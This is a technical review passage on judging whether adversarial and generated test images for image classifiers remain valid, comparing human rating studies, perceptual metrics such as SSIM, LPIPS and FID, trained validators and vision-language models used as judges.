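Sometimes people disagree because an image looks like two classes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) presents Mimicry, a generator that looks for such cases by searching for images that the classifier scores about equally for two classes. About 20 people per dataset then ticked every class they could recognise in ten images from each generator. On MNIST, they recognised a digit in Mimicry's images 96.5% of the time. They reported the original class 46% of the time and the class on the other side of the decision boundary 42% of the time.

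These averages could come from ten images that each look like both digits, or from five clear 5s and five clear 6s. The classifier's uncertainty is reasonable in the first case but a fault in the second. Readers can tell the two apart only by seeing the answers for each image, so a study of ambiguous images has to publish them.

Ordinary pixel attacks can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best classifier and judged 727 invalid, so 72% were valid. They called 39% of the invalid images "deceptive" because most people who viewed them gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

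The rule for accepting an image was lenient. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image, which counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Suppose an image's original class is "cat", but it looks equally like a cat and a dog, and each labeller picks one of the two at random. At least two will pick "cat" 69% of the time, so the rule would accept the image that often even before considering confidence. The rule limits the effect of lucky guesses among ten classes, but it doesn't identify images that look equally like two of them.

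If people are equally likely to read an image as a 5 or a 6, two raters will agree half the time, and their agreement will make the image seem clear. With ten raters, the chance that at least nine agree is about 2%.

An "unsure" option helps but doesn't catch every ambiguous image. In the HyNeA study, raters chose it for only 2.5% to 7.5% of images, depending on the generator. But their agreement was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they evidently often gave definite answers that contradicted each other. *CNS-Bench* (2025) offers a middle option for generated photographs, "partly class", for raters who recognise parts of the class but are not very sure. Its raters know the intended class from the start, so some may accept a picture they could not have named unprompted.

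Once enough people have labelled an image, the researcher can compare the classifier's label with the distribution of theirs. The table shows how this would work for an image made from a 5 and labelled by 20 people.

| People's answers | Classifier's answer | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 say 5, one says 6 | 6 | A true error |
| One says 5, 19 say 6 | 6 | Correct, because the label changed |
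| One says 5, 19 say 6 | 2 | An error, although the label changed |
| 11 say 5, 9 say 6 | 6 | Ambiguous, and no error |
| 11 say 5, 9 say 6 | 2 | An error, whichever reading is right |
| Most say "none of these" | 6 | Invalid |

A majority vote misleads most in the fourth row. It would make 5 the true label and count the classifier's answer of 6 as a failure, even though nearly half of the people also answered 6. If the classifier had returned 6 with 99% confidence, a tester might still object that it should have been less sure, but that overconfidence needs a separate measure and shouldn't be counted as a wrong label.

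## Comparing generated and clean images with perceptual metrics

Every new batch of images needs a new human study, so many papers on adversarial attacks use perceptual metrics instead to support their claims about appearance. A *paired metric* compares an adversarial image with the clean image it came from, while a *set metric* compares a collection of adversarial images with a collection of clean ones. Reconstruction tests use some of the same formulas to compare an image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

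### Paired metrics

The simplest paired metrics are norms of the pixel changes. L₀ counts the changed pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. Papers often convert the mean squared error (MSE) to a *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is −10 log₁₀(MSE). A typical pixel error of 10% of the range gives 20 decibels, and an error of about 3% gives 30.

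Suppose an MNIST digit contains a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels white and another black, so L₂ is √40, or about 6.3, and L∞ is 1, its maximum, even though the digit looks the same. Adding a white bar of eight pixels that closes the lower loop of a 5 turns it into a 6, but L₂ is only √8, or about 2.8.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in both images. If the patches have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, then

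SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)].

The small constants c and d, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

SSIM can distinguish between changes that have the same pixel norms. For a nearly uniform grey patch with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Randomly adding 0.1 to half the pixels and subtracting it from the rest gives about 0.37, although L₂ and L∞ are the same in both cases. But SSIM handles shifts poorly. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. The covariance becomes negative and SSIM falls to almost −1, its worst value, although the pattern looks the same.

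*Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS) compares the two images inside a trained neural network. At layer l, the network describes each position (h, v) with a list of numbers. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, giving aₗ for one image and bₗ for the other, and computes

LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(h, v) − bₗ(h, v))‖².

Here Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its own weight in wₗ. The weights come from training on human judgements about which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. A lower LPIPS means greater similarity. TOPIQ, a newer metric, is a network trained on human ratings of image quality. It uses the picture's content to determine which local distortions matter most, and a higher score is better.

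All these metrics need a clean original to compare against. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, compare their attack with NatADiff, which generates each image from a class label, and point out that NatADiff's images have no clean reference. Scoring such an image against a photograph of the same class would mostly measure how much two unrelated images differ. Even when an original exists, a paired metric measures how close the new image is to it, not whether the new image looks natural. For example, if the original shows a dog, a convincing photograph of that dog in a different pose would score badly.

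### Set metrics

Set metrics usually pass every image through a trained network and compare the resulting lists of features. The *Fréchet distance* summarises each collection by its average feature list μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. *DASH* (2025), a paper on combining attacks, gives the formula as

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

where r stands for the real images, g for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With features from the Inception classifier, this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). For a single feature, the formula reduces to

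(μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)².

Because the formula works with averages, a collection can score well even if some of its images are broken. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the clean images. If an attack ruins 1% of the images, moving their feature by 10, and leaves the rest intact, the Fréchet distance is about 0.18. If it moves the feature of every image by 0.5, a change people might not notice, the distance is 0.25.

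The *kernel distance* compares two collections of images using a function that measures how similar a pair of images is. It adds the average similarities within the two collections, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero when images are as similar to those in the other collection as to those in their own.

Four other metrics use a neighbourhood around each image in feature space, extending to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same collection. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one clean neighbourhood, and *recall* is the share of clean images that fall inside at least one generated neighbourhood. *Density* is the average number of clean neighbourhoods that contain each generated image, divided by five. *Coverage* is the share of clean neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image. Precision comes closest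 to checking individual images, but it can detect only faults that change the features.

The result also depends on which clean images are used for comparison. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), which studies steering diffusion models towards particular subjects, notes that FID against all of ImageNet rises both when steering ruins the images and when it succeeds in producing only birds. A second FID, against bird photographs, separates the two cases. The paper also warns that FID does not detect images leaving the data manifold, and that a favourable classifier result does not rule this out, because the classifier may be responding to artefacts. Only two of the 17 method papers it surveyed reported a metric designed to detect such departures.

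Neither family of metrics tests whether an image still belongs to its original class. Adding the eight-pixel bar turned a 5 into a 6 but produced a smaller L₂ distance than a harmless shift. If a program turned every 5 in a dataset into a well-drawn 6 and an equal number of 6s into well-drawn 5s, the dataset as a whole would hardly change. Set metrics would show a near-perfect match, even though the original label of every altered image would be wrong.

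### SCOOTER's metrics against its ratings

Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight metrics for the six attacks in SCOOTER: TOPIQ, the six set metrics above and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The last of these compares the collections along many directions in feature space. The features came from DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels. To combine the metrics, they ranked the attacks on each one and gave each attack 0 to 5 points for its rank. The total, called a Borda score, can reach 40.

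The table lists the attacks by the gap between people's average ratings of clean and adversarial images, smallest first. The image counts are calculated from the success rates.

| Attack | Successful images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Borda score (higher is better) | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 17 | 1.106 |
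| ACA | about 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 11 | 1.870 |
| SemanticAdv | about 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 21 | 1.984 |
| DiffAttack | about 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 21 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | about 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 19 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool (NCF) | about 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 31 | 2.716 |

NCF, which recolours whole regions of a photograph, had by far the best Borda score but did worst with human raters. Its precision was 0.999, while AdvPP, which people found most convincing, had the lowest precision at 0.958. The Fréchet distance alone ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to the average human ratings of their adversarial images.

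One likely reason is that the features respond weakly to colour. DINOv2 is trained to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, which helps it recognise an object under different lighting. An image of a dog whose coat has been recoloured bright red may therefore stay close to the original in feature space, although anyone can see the edit. The Fréchet distance can understate recolouring further, because changes that move the features of different images in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average.

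The number of images probably matters at least as much. The metrics used only successful images, and NCF succeeded on 92% of the photographs while AdvPP succeeded on 8%. Attacks with more images generally had lower Fréchet distances (rank correlation −0.83). A collection of 241 images can vary in at most 240 independent directions, whereas a common version of DINOv2 describes each image with 1,024 numbers. The collection's covariance matrix lacks much of the variation found in a larger one, so the Fréchet distance would be high even for unaltered images. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) likewise warns that FID is sensitive to sample size and preprocessing when adversarial sets are small.

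The image sets also differ in subject. The 2,966 clean photographs cover nearly all of ImageNet's thousand classes, about three per class. AdvPP's 241 images can show at most 241 of those classes, while NCF's images are recoloured versions of almost all the clean photographs. If the calculation used every clean photograph, as the paper states, part of AdvPP's distance comes from the classes its images leave out.

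However, the published figures leave some doubt about which clean photographs the paper used. AdvPP's density of 1.394 means that each of its images lay in about seven clean neighbourhoods on average, or about 1,680 for all 241 images. The images could therefore have reached at most 57% of 2,966 neighbourhoods, but the paper reports a coverage of 98%. It must have used a smaller clean collection for at least the coverage metric.

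Sample size affects the kernel distance less, because the usual estimator corrects for it. With this metric, AdvPP moves from last place to second and NCF falls from first to third. The kernel distance still does not match human judgement well, since it ranks DiffAttack and ACA far behind NCF.

To control for these effects, researchers could compare attacks using equal numbers of images made from the same seeds. They could also measure the distance between the full clean collection and the clean seeds on which each attack succeeded. If the 241 clean seeds were almost as far from the full collection as AdvPP's images are, the attack would account for little of the distance.

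Results in *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) suggest that the Fréchet distance can agree with people when image counts are similar. *ScoreAdv* reports an FID of 48.6 for DiffAttack, 69.6 for cAdv and 70.9 for NCF. SCOOTER's participants ranked the three attacks in the same order, but SCOOTER's Fréchet distances put them in the reverse order. *ScoreAdv* started from 1,000 photographs, and each attack fooled its ResNet-50 target at least 87% of the time, so the image counts were probably similar. It also used Inception features instead of DINOv2, which could explain part of the difference from SCOOTER's distances.

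Shaar and colleagues ran every attack on the same 1,000 photographs. The table covers the four attacks in their human study and compares the metrics for images made using ResNet-50 with the share of images that people judged original.

| Attack | Judged original | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 49.0 | 0.124 | 23.3 |
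| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 95.8 | 0.323 | 25.9 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 96.9 | 0.235 | 22.3 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 121.1 | 0.232 | 26.9 |

FID ranked the four attacks in the same order as people did, while PSNR gave its best score to P2FA, the attack people caught most often. Four attacks are too few to prove much, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order. But SCOOTER's result does not show that the Fréchet distance always favours obvious edits.

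### Predicting the ratings of single images

Set metrics give one score per attack, so they cannot show which of an attack's images people would find convincing. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 paired metrics on this task. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between a metric's scores and people's average rating of each adversarial image. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rank the images in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

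| Attack | Best metric | Its correlation | TOPIQ's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 |

TOPIQ's scores correlated most consistently with human judgments, but the correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. PieAPP, another network trained on human comparisons, did best on cAdv. SSIM did worst of the 15 metrics on SemanticAdv, with a correlation of 0.071.

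Some of these correlations are low partly because the ratings are noisy. NCF's images had very few ratings each, and nearly all the images looked clearly modified, so there was little variation to predict. Noise is a weaker explanation for AdvPP, whose images had many more ratings each. Participants also never saw an adversarial image beside its original, so an image redrawn by ACA could look fairly natural to them and still score poorly on a metric that compares it with the original.

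### Where paired metrics work

Paired metrics can predict human ratings very well under the right conditions. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks that add noise-like changes, each at five strengths, to 12 ImageNet photographs. The changes in the resulting 360 adversarial images ranged from unnoticeable to severe. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each adversarial image beside its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

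Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) had the highest rank correlation with these ratings of the metrics tested, at 0.973, while SSIM's was 0.939. SCOOTER tested 15 metrics, including these two, and found that none reliably tracked people's ratings.

The wide range of attack strengths made high correlations easier to achieve. A metric that sorted the images correctly into five equally large groups by severity, but ordered them at random within each group, would still have a rank correlation of 0.96. High correlations in this experiment therefore mainly require a metric to distinguish weak attacks from strong ones, and do not establish that it can predict which of two faint changes people would notice. The participants also compared each image with its original, as a paired metric does.

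SSIM or MAD is therefore a reasonable way to compare different strengths of a noise attack when the original is available and the objects have not moved. The experiment did not cover recolouring, redrawing or images without an original. Relying on a pixel limit alone is risky even for noise-like attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that four attacks with the same pixel budget of 16 differed in how visible they were. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack and 54% from SSA-CWA, but only about 30% from each of the other two. Participants were told that half the images were clean, but all 40 were altered, so the percentages only compare the attacks with each other. In a separate test that included clean images, people identified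 42% of the images from M-Attack-V2, one of the less visible attacks, as altered.

### Claims of realism in recent attack papers

Huang and Tang call ScoreAdv's images "natural" and compare the attack with seven others. The main paper supports this description with four metrics and example images, but no human ratings. ScoreAdv came first on every metric, but its lead over the second-placed attack, AdvDiffuser, was small: an FID of 44.9 against 45.4, an LPIPS of 0.124 against 0.137, a PSNR of 30.8 against 30.1, and an SSIM of 0.832 against 0.830. These figures suggest that ScoreAdv's images are slightly closer to clean photographs than AdvDiffuser's by these measures. Judging whether they look natural would require scores for clean photographs, but the comparison includes only attacks.

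Shaar and colleagues removed parts of their attack to see what each contributes, and this ablation shows why such a baseline matters. Encoding and decoding clean photographs with their VAE, without attacking them, gave an FID of 34.6 and an LPIPS of 0.118. DiffAttack's LPIPS in the same study was 0.124, almost the same as for the unattacked copies.

Shaar and colleagues claim that a decoder trained on many images keeps the attack's changes "aligned with the image manifold". They measured how quickly the changes vary across the picture and found that the attack produces mostly broad, smooth changes, whereas pixel-based attacks produce more fine noise. This supports a claim about smoothness but doesn't establish alignment with the manifold, because a large blurry stain is also smooth and can lie far from it. They also asked people about the images and published the results, which were poor.

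Papers on face recognition make even stronger claims. *DiffAttack* (2026) concludes from FID, PSNR and SSIM that its faces are "visually indistinguishable". (It shares its name with the older attack tested in SCOOTER.) PSNR and SSIM measure how close an image is to its original, and FID measures how similar two sets of images are, so none of them tests whether a person could pick out an altered face.

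Reporting several metrics also lets researchers choose the most favourable one after seeing the results. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), two rival attacks on face recognition had better FIDs than the paper's own attack, which had better PSNR and SSIM. The paper then argues that preserving the structure of the original face is "arguably more critical" for a stealthy attack. That may be true when the victim knows the original photograph, but the argument would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the main metric beforehand. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine metrics because they can disagree on adversarial images. It also notes that attacks can optimise for these metrics, as they can for reconstruction error.

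In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) altered the starting noise of a diffusion model until its pictures fooled detectors of AI-generated images. They call the 6,000 results "on-manifold" because the unmodified generator produced them from a text prompt. This is true by definition if the manifold means everything the generator can produce, and that definition suits their purpose of training detectors on the generator's own output. But being on-manifold in this sense does not establish that the pictures lie near real photographs. The group inspected examples and found them coherent, but reports no measurement of distance from real images.

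Jiang and colleagues claim that their attack preserves the main subject of a picture, which matches their measurements more closely. They used DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, to compare the subject's features before and after the attack. They also measured how much the subject's outlines in the two pictures overlapped, and asked people to name the subject. They do not infer from these results that the pictures look unedited.

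A metric can leave out the worst failures, as happened in one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons. They adapted NatADiff to the same task, and with strong settings it fooled the classifier in 98.8% of cases. Its images had an average feature similarity of 0.746, where 1 means identical, but they could calculate this only for the 51% of cases in which a program found the subject both before and after the attack. Images in which the attack destroyed the subject so thoroughly that the program no longer found it therefore did not lower the average.

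## Trained validators and vision-language models as substitutes for human judges

Reconstruction errors and perceptual metrics only partly match what people see in an image. Some researchers instead measure distance in a neural network's feature space, train a network on human judgments, or ask a vision-language model, which takes an image and written instructions and produces text, whether the image is valid. Maryam and colleagues compared all three approaches with the reconstruction tests DAIV and SelfOracle, using images that had fooled a classifier and that people had already judged.

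### Distance from a centre

Deep Support Vector Data Description (DeepSVDD) trains a network φ that turns each image into a list of features. It uses only clean images and pulls their features towards a fixed centre c by minimising the average squared distance

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖².

A network could reach zero by giving every image the same features, so developers restrict its architecture to prevent this. A second version also learns a radius R and minimises

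R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

The first term shrinks the sphere around c, and the second adds a penalty for each clean image left outside. The setting ν limits the share of training images that may lie outside. The validator rejects a new image if its features are farther than R from the centre.

Features learned for recognising objects should depend less on exact pixel values than a reconstruction error does. But DeepSVDD's single sphere suits only data that form one compact cluster. Suppose a feature is close to −5 for half the clean images and 5 for the other half. The centre that minimises the average squared distance to these values is 0, so an image with a feature value of 0 gets the best possible score, although no clean image has a value near 0. Maryam and colleagues attribute DeepSVDD's poor result on ImageNet to this kind of spread.

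They also let up to 10% of the training images lie outside the sphere. If the validator rejects new valid images at that rate, then on a batch with few invalid images it will agree with people less often than accepting every image would. In a batch with 5% invalid images, for example, a validator that caught all of them would agree with people 90.5% of the time, while accepting everything would give 95%.

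### A network trained on human verdicts

Maryam and colleagues propose DeepNaqqal, a validator that learns from images people have labelled valid or invalid. For MNIST and SVHN, they reused the images and labels from the original benchmark. For ImageNet, they used their expanded set of 480 images, again excluding those whose validity the two judges disagreed on. The judges had chosen among the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier most often returned by mistake, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

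DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and replaces its last part with a new one that outputs "valid" or "invalid". Training adjusts only the new part. Training used 70% of the images and testing used the other 30%, with the same mix of generators and verdicts in both sets.

Invalid images were scarce. MNIST had only 19, so about 13 were available for training. Whenever a generator had fewer than 100 valid or 100 invalid training images, the program could fill the gap with copies that were cropped, slightly rotated, or slightly altered in colour and sharpness. It kept a copy only if the classifier under test still got it wrong. These copies help balance the training data, but they can't add new kinds of unreadable image, and nearly all the invalid digits came from one generator, DeepXplore.

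The table gives each validator's agreement with people on the test images, averaged over seven runs. LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are vision-language models. The last row is calculated from the human verdicts for MNIST and SVHN, and is an estimate for ImageNet.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal, based on VGG16 | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DeepNaqqal, based on a smaller network | 0.972 | 0.769 | not tested |
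| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| Accept everything | 0.96 | 0.81 | about 0.95 |

DeepNaqqal based on VGG16 is the only validator that beat the baseline of accepting every image as valid on all three datasets. Its margin over that baseline is about 2 points on MNIST, 5 on SVHN and 1 on ImageNet. No other method beat DeepNaqqal on any of the three.

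The ImageNet scores are high mainly because so few of the images were invalid, and none of the invalid ones came from DLFuzz or Feature Perturbations. DAIV agreed with people on 98.3% of DeepXplore's images and 77.3% of Sinvad's. It had accepted every ImageNet image in the original benchmark, and if it did so again, these percentages are the shares of valid images. In that case, the published rates imply about 441 images, 22 of them invalid, and a test set of 133, 7 of them invalid. Accepting all 133 gives 126/133 = 0.947, which is exactly DAIV's score. DeepNaqqal's 0.961 corresponds to about five errors instead of seven.

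DeepSVDD's reported figure of 0.684 on ImageNet seems inconsistent with the paper's results for each generator, which range from 0.76 to 1.00. The true figure may be nearer 0.9, which is still below the rate a validator would get by accepting every image.

Although Maryam and colleagues report only agreement, it sets a lower limit on recall, the share of invalid images that a validator caught. If a share q of the images is invalid and agreement is a, the validator can have missed at most a share 1 − a of all images, so

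recall ≥ 1 − (1 − a)/q.

For DeepNaqqal this gives about 50% on MNIST and about 25% on SVHN and ImageNet. The actual figures may be much higher, since some of its errors were probably rejections of valid images. The MNIST and ImageNet test sets each contained only six or seven invalid images, too few to estimate recall on a new batch reliably, even with exact counts.

On ImageNet, DeepNaqqal also validates images using features from VGG16, the same pretrained network that is under test. An attack that fools VGG16 may distort those features as well. Building the validator on a different network would remove this doubt.

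### New generators and fewer labels

A tester with a new generator has no labels for its images. To simulate this situation, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on images from all generators but one and tested it on images from the one left out. The table averages the results over the generators in each dataset.

| Dataset | DeepNaqqal | GPT-5.1 | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.959 |
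| SVHN | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.920 | 0.939 |

The paper describes this as the most stable performance of the validators compared, which is fair, but on average DeepNaqqal did about as well as accepting every image. It did better on some SVHN images, agreeing with people on 74% of DeepJanus's and 87% of DeepXplore's, compared with 61% and 76% for accepting everything. It lost most of this advantage by rejecting readable house numbers from DLFuzz and Sinvad.

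When Sinvad's images were left out of training on ImageNet, DeepNaqqal's agreement was 0.773, the same as DAIV's. Only about two invalid images remained in the training data, so DeepNaqqal had almost no examples of incoherent patchworks to learn from. After training on some of Sinvad's images, it reached 0.863 on the rest, compared with 0.778 for DAIV.

The clearest success was on DeepXplore's digits, where DeepNaqqal agreed with human judges 98% of the time after training on other DeepXplore digits. Accepting every digit would give 81% agreement, and both reconstruction tests scored far below that. DeepNaqqal must therefore have caught at least about nine in ten of the unreadable digits. Its agreement fell to 84% when DeepXplore was left out of training, so labelling some images from the generator being tested seems to matter more than having many labels from other generators.

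Maryam and colleagues also trained with less data. With a tenth of the data, agreement fell by only 1 to 3 points, but on MNIST and ImageNet a validator that accepts nearly every image also scores about 95%. The SVHN results are more informative because a fifth of the images were invalid. Agreement there was 0.856 with half the training data (about 128 images) and 0.818 with 30%, which is barely better than accepting every image.

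### Asking a vision-language model

Maryam and colleagues gave each vision-language model a description of what counts as valid for the dataset and asked for a yes-or-no answer on one image at a time. They included no labelled examples because, in early trials, the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

On every dataset, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and LLaVA all did worse than a rule that accepts every image. Their worst failures on digits were rejections of readable images. Of the 99 readable digits generated by DLFuzz, GPT-5.1 rejected 73 and GPT-4o rejected 53. LLaVA rejected only four, but it agreed with people on only 32% of the digits from Feature Perturbations.

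Maryam and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such digits in training. The wording of the question may also have contributed. People chose which digit they saw, or said there was none, while the models had to decide whether the image was a plausible instance of the domain. A grey, noisy 5 is easy to read but arguably implausible as an MNIST digit. A fairer test would give the models the same multiple-choice question as the people.

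Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o about imperceptibility instead. The model rated SCOOTER's clean photographs and 6,924 adversarial images, one per request, using the human participants' scale from −2 to +2 and instructions close to theirs. In the table, an image counts as flagged if its rating was negative.

| Images | Flagged as modified | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
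| Clean photographs | at most 4% | 1.81 | 0.59 to 1.03 |
| Natural Color Fool | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemanticAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest. As a filter for single images, it would have accepted about 70% of AdvPP's results, although people on average rated them as modified. It did better as a test of a whole attack. Its average ratings of clean and AdvPP images differ by 1.3 points, far more than SCOOTER's margin of 0.2, so even for AdvPP they would not have supported a claim of imperceptibility. Rating 2,966 images cost about $5 at 2025 prices, compared with roughly $290 for a human study, so GPT-4o could cheaply rule out an obviously visible attack before anyone recruits participants.

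Newer models are much better at a related task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 66 real portraits and 132 AI-generated ones from an earlier study of 1,667 adults. The score weighted real and generated portraits equally. People in their twenties scored 88.5%. The best models from June 2026 scored about 87%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 detected every generated portrait but called 15 of the 66 real ones AI-generated, so it scored 88.6%.

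That kind of bias matters for a validator, and it can hide how well a model distinguishes the two groups. The standard measure of this ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of generated images that the model flags, F is the share of real ones that it flags, and z converts each share to a position on a standard normal distribution. For Claude Fable 5, after a small correction for its perfect H, this is 2.67 + 0.73 ≈ 3.4, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. Under the usual assumptions, a judge with the same d′ but no bias would get about 96% of both groups right. A tester could move towards that figure by adjusting the threshold on labelled images, but only if the model returns a graded score that tracks its accuracy.

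The direction of the bias changes with the model and the task. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, four models correctly accepted all 200 real images but missed many synthetic ones. GPT-5.1, which had rejected most of DLFuzz's readable digits, caught only 32% of the synthetic images, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 58%. Models can also change their answers between runs. Kim and colleagues ran each model six times, mostly with different labelled examples, and each changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits.

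Vision-language models may match human judges more closely when asked narrower questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compares a model's answers to specific questions about a picture with the majority answer of three people. The model and the majority agreed on pass or fail for 348 of 365 questions (95%). On 117 questions where the answer depended on particular evidence in the picture, they agreed 68% of the time when the model answered directly and 92% when it first had to ground its answer in that evidence.

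Three models agreed with each other on over 96% of the 365 questions. If they were about equally accurate, any two of them shared more than half of their mistakes, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

None of these three studies used adversarial images, and telling real images from AI-generated ones is a different task from telling valid inputs from invalid ones. Given the portrait results, a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o on SCOOTER's images. But those results don't show how often it would wrongly reject a readable digit, so a tester has to measure that on the images being checked.

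### Combining metrics with a limited number of labels

HiL-TV, by Ghobari and colleagues, asks people only about images that its own classifier finds difficult. It needs the original of each altered image and describes the pair by 13 metrics, including SSIM, PSNR, reconstruction error and distances between learned features. The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a random part of the dataset, and a small classifier learns to predict their verdicts from the metrics.
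2. The classifier predicts the remaining verdicts and keeps those in which its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. People label a random batch of the remaining pairs.
4. The classifier retrains on all the verdicts so far, and the procedure returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on the same power-equipment and CIFAR-10 images they had used to test reconstruction error. The power-equipment images came from a company that inspects such equipment for faults. It made nine weather edits of each of 847 photographs, producing 7,623 altered images. Two trained labellers rejected images with missing equipment, severe distortion or invented objects. They could not tell whether an edit had added or removed a cracked insulator, so company experts checked every image the labellers passed. After the group removed disagreements, 6,493 pairs remained, 54% of them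 valid. The CIFAR-10 set had 1,574 pairs, 81% of them valid.

HiL-TV's published accuracy covers the whole dataset, including the images that people labelled, which count as correct. The fourth column of the table excludes those images. The last column estimates the overall accuracy if people labelled the same share of images, chosen at random, and the tester accepted the rest.

| Dataset | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other images | Overall accuracy if the rest are accepted |
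|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96% | 95% | 63% |
| Power equipment | 43% | 99% | 98% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The method saved a lot of work on the power-equipment images and much less on CIFAR-10. These results come from the best of 720 configurations for each dataset, and choosing that configuration required knowing the correct verdict for every image. A user without those verdicts would probably get somewhat worse results.

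In a separate comparison with equal numbers of labels, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the metrics without the repeated labelling and about 75% for a threshold on reconstruction error alone. On the power-equipment images, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with validity (0.02), while the similarity of learned features had a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues think the autoencoder probably needed a design better suited to these images.

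### Dividing the work and estimating the error

The results support using an automatic validator to sort images and people to measure how well it sorted them. The tester first runs the validator on the whole batch, then draws one random sample from the accepted images and another from the rejected ones. Several people label each sampled image without knowing the validator's decision. The sample of rejected images is needed to detect valid images that the validator wrongly rejected. Labels used to train the validator or set its threshold can't be reused for this check. The labels that HiL-TV collects in its loop are also unsuitable, because they come from the images that were hardest for it to classify.

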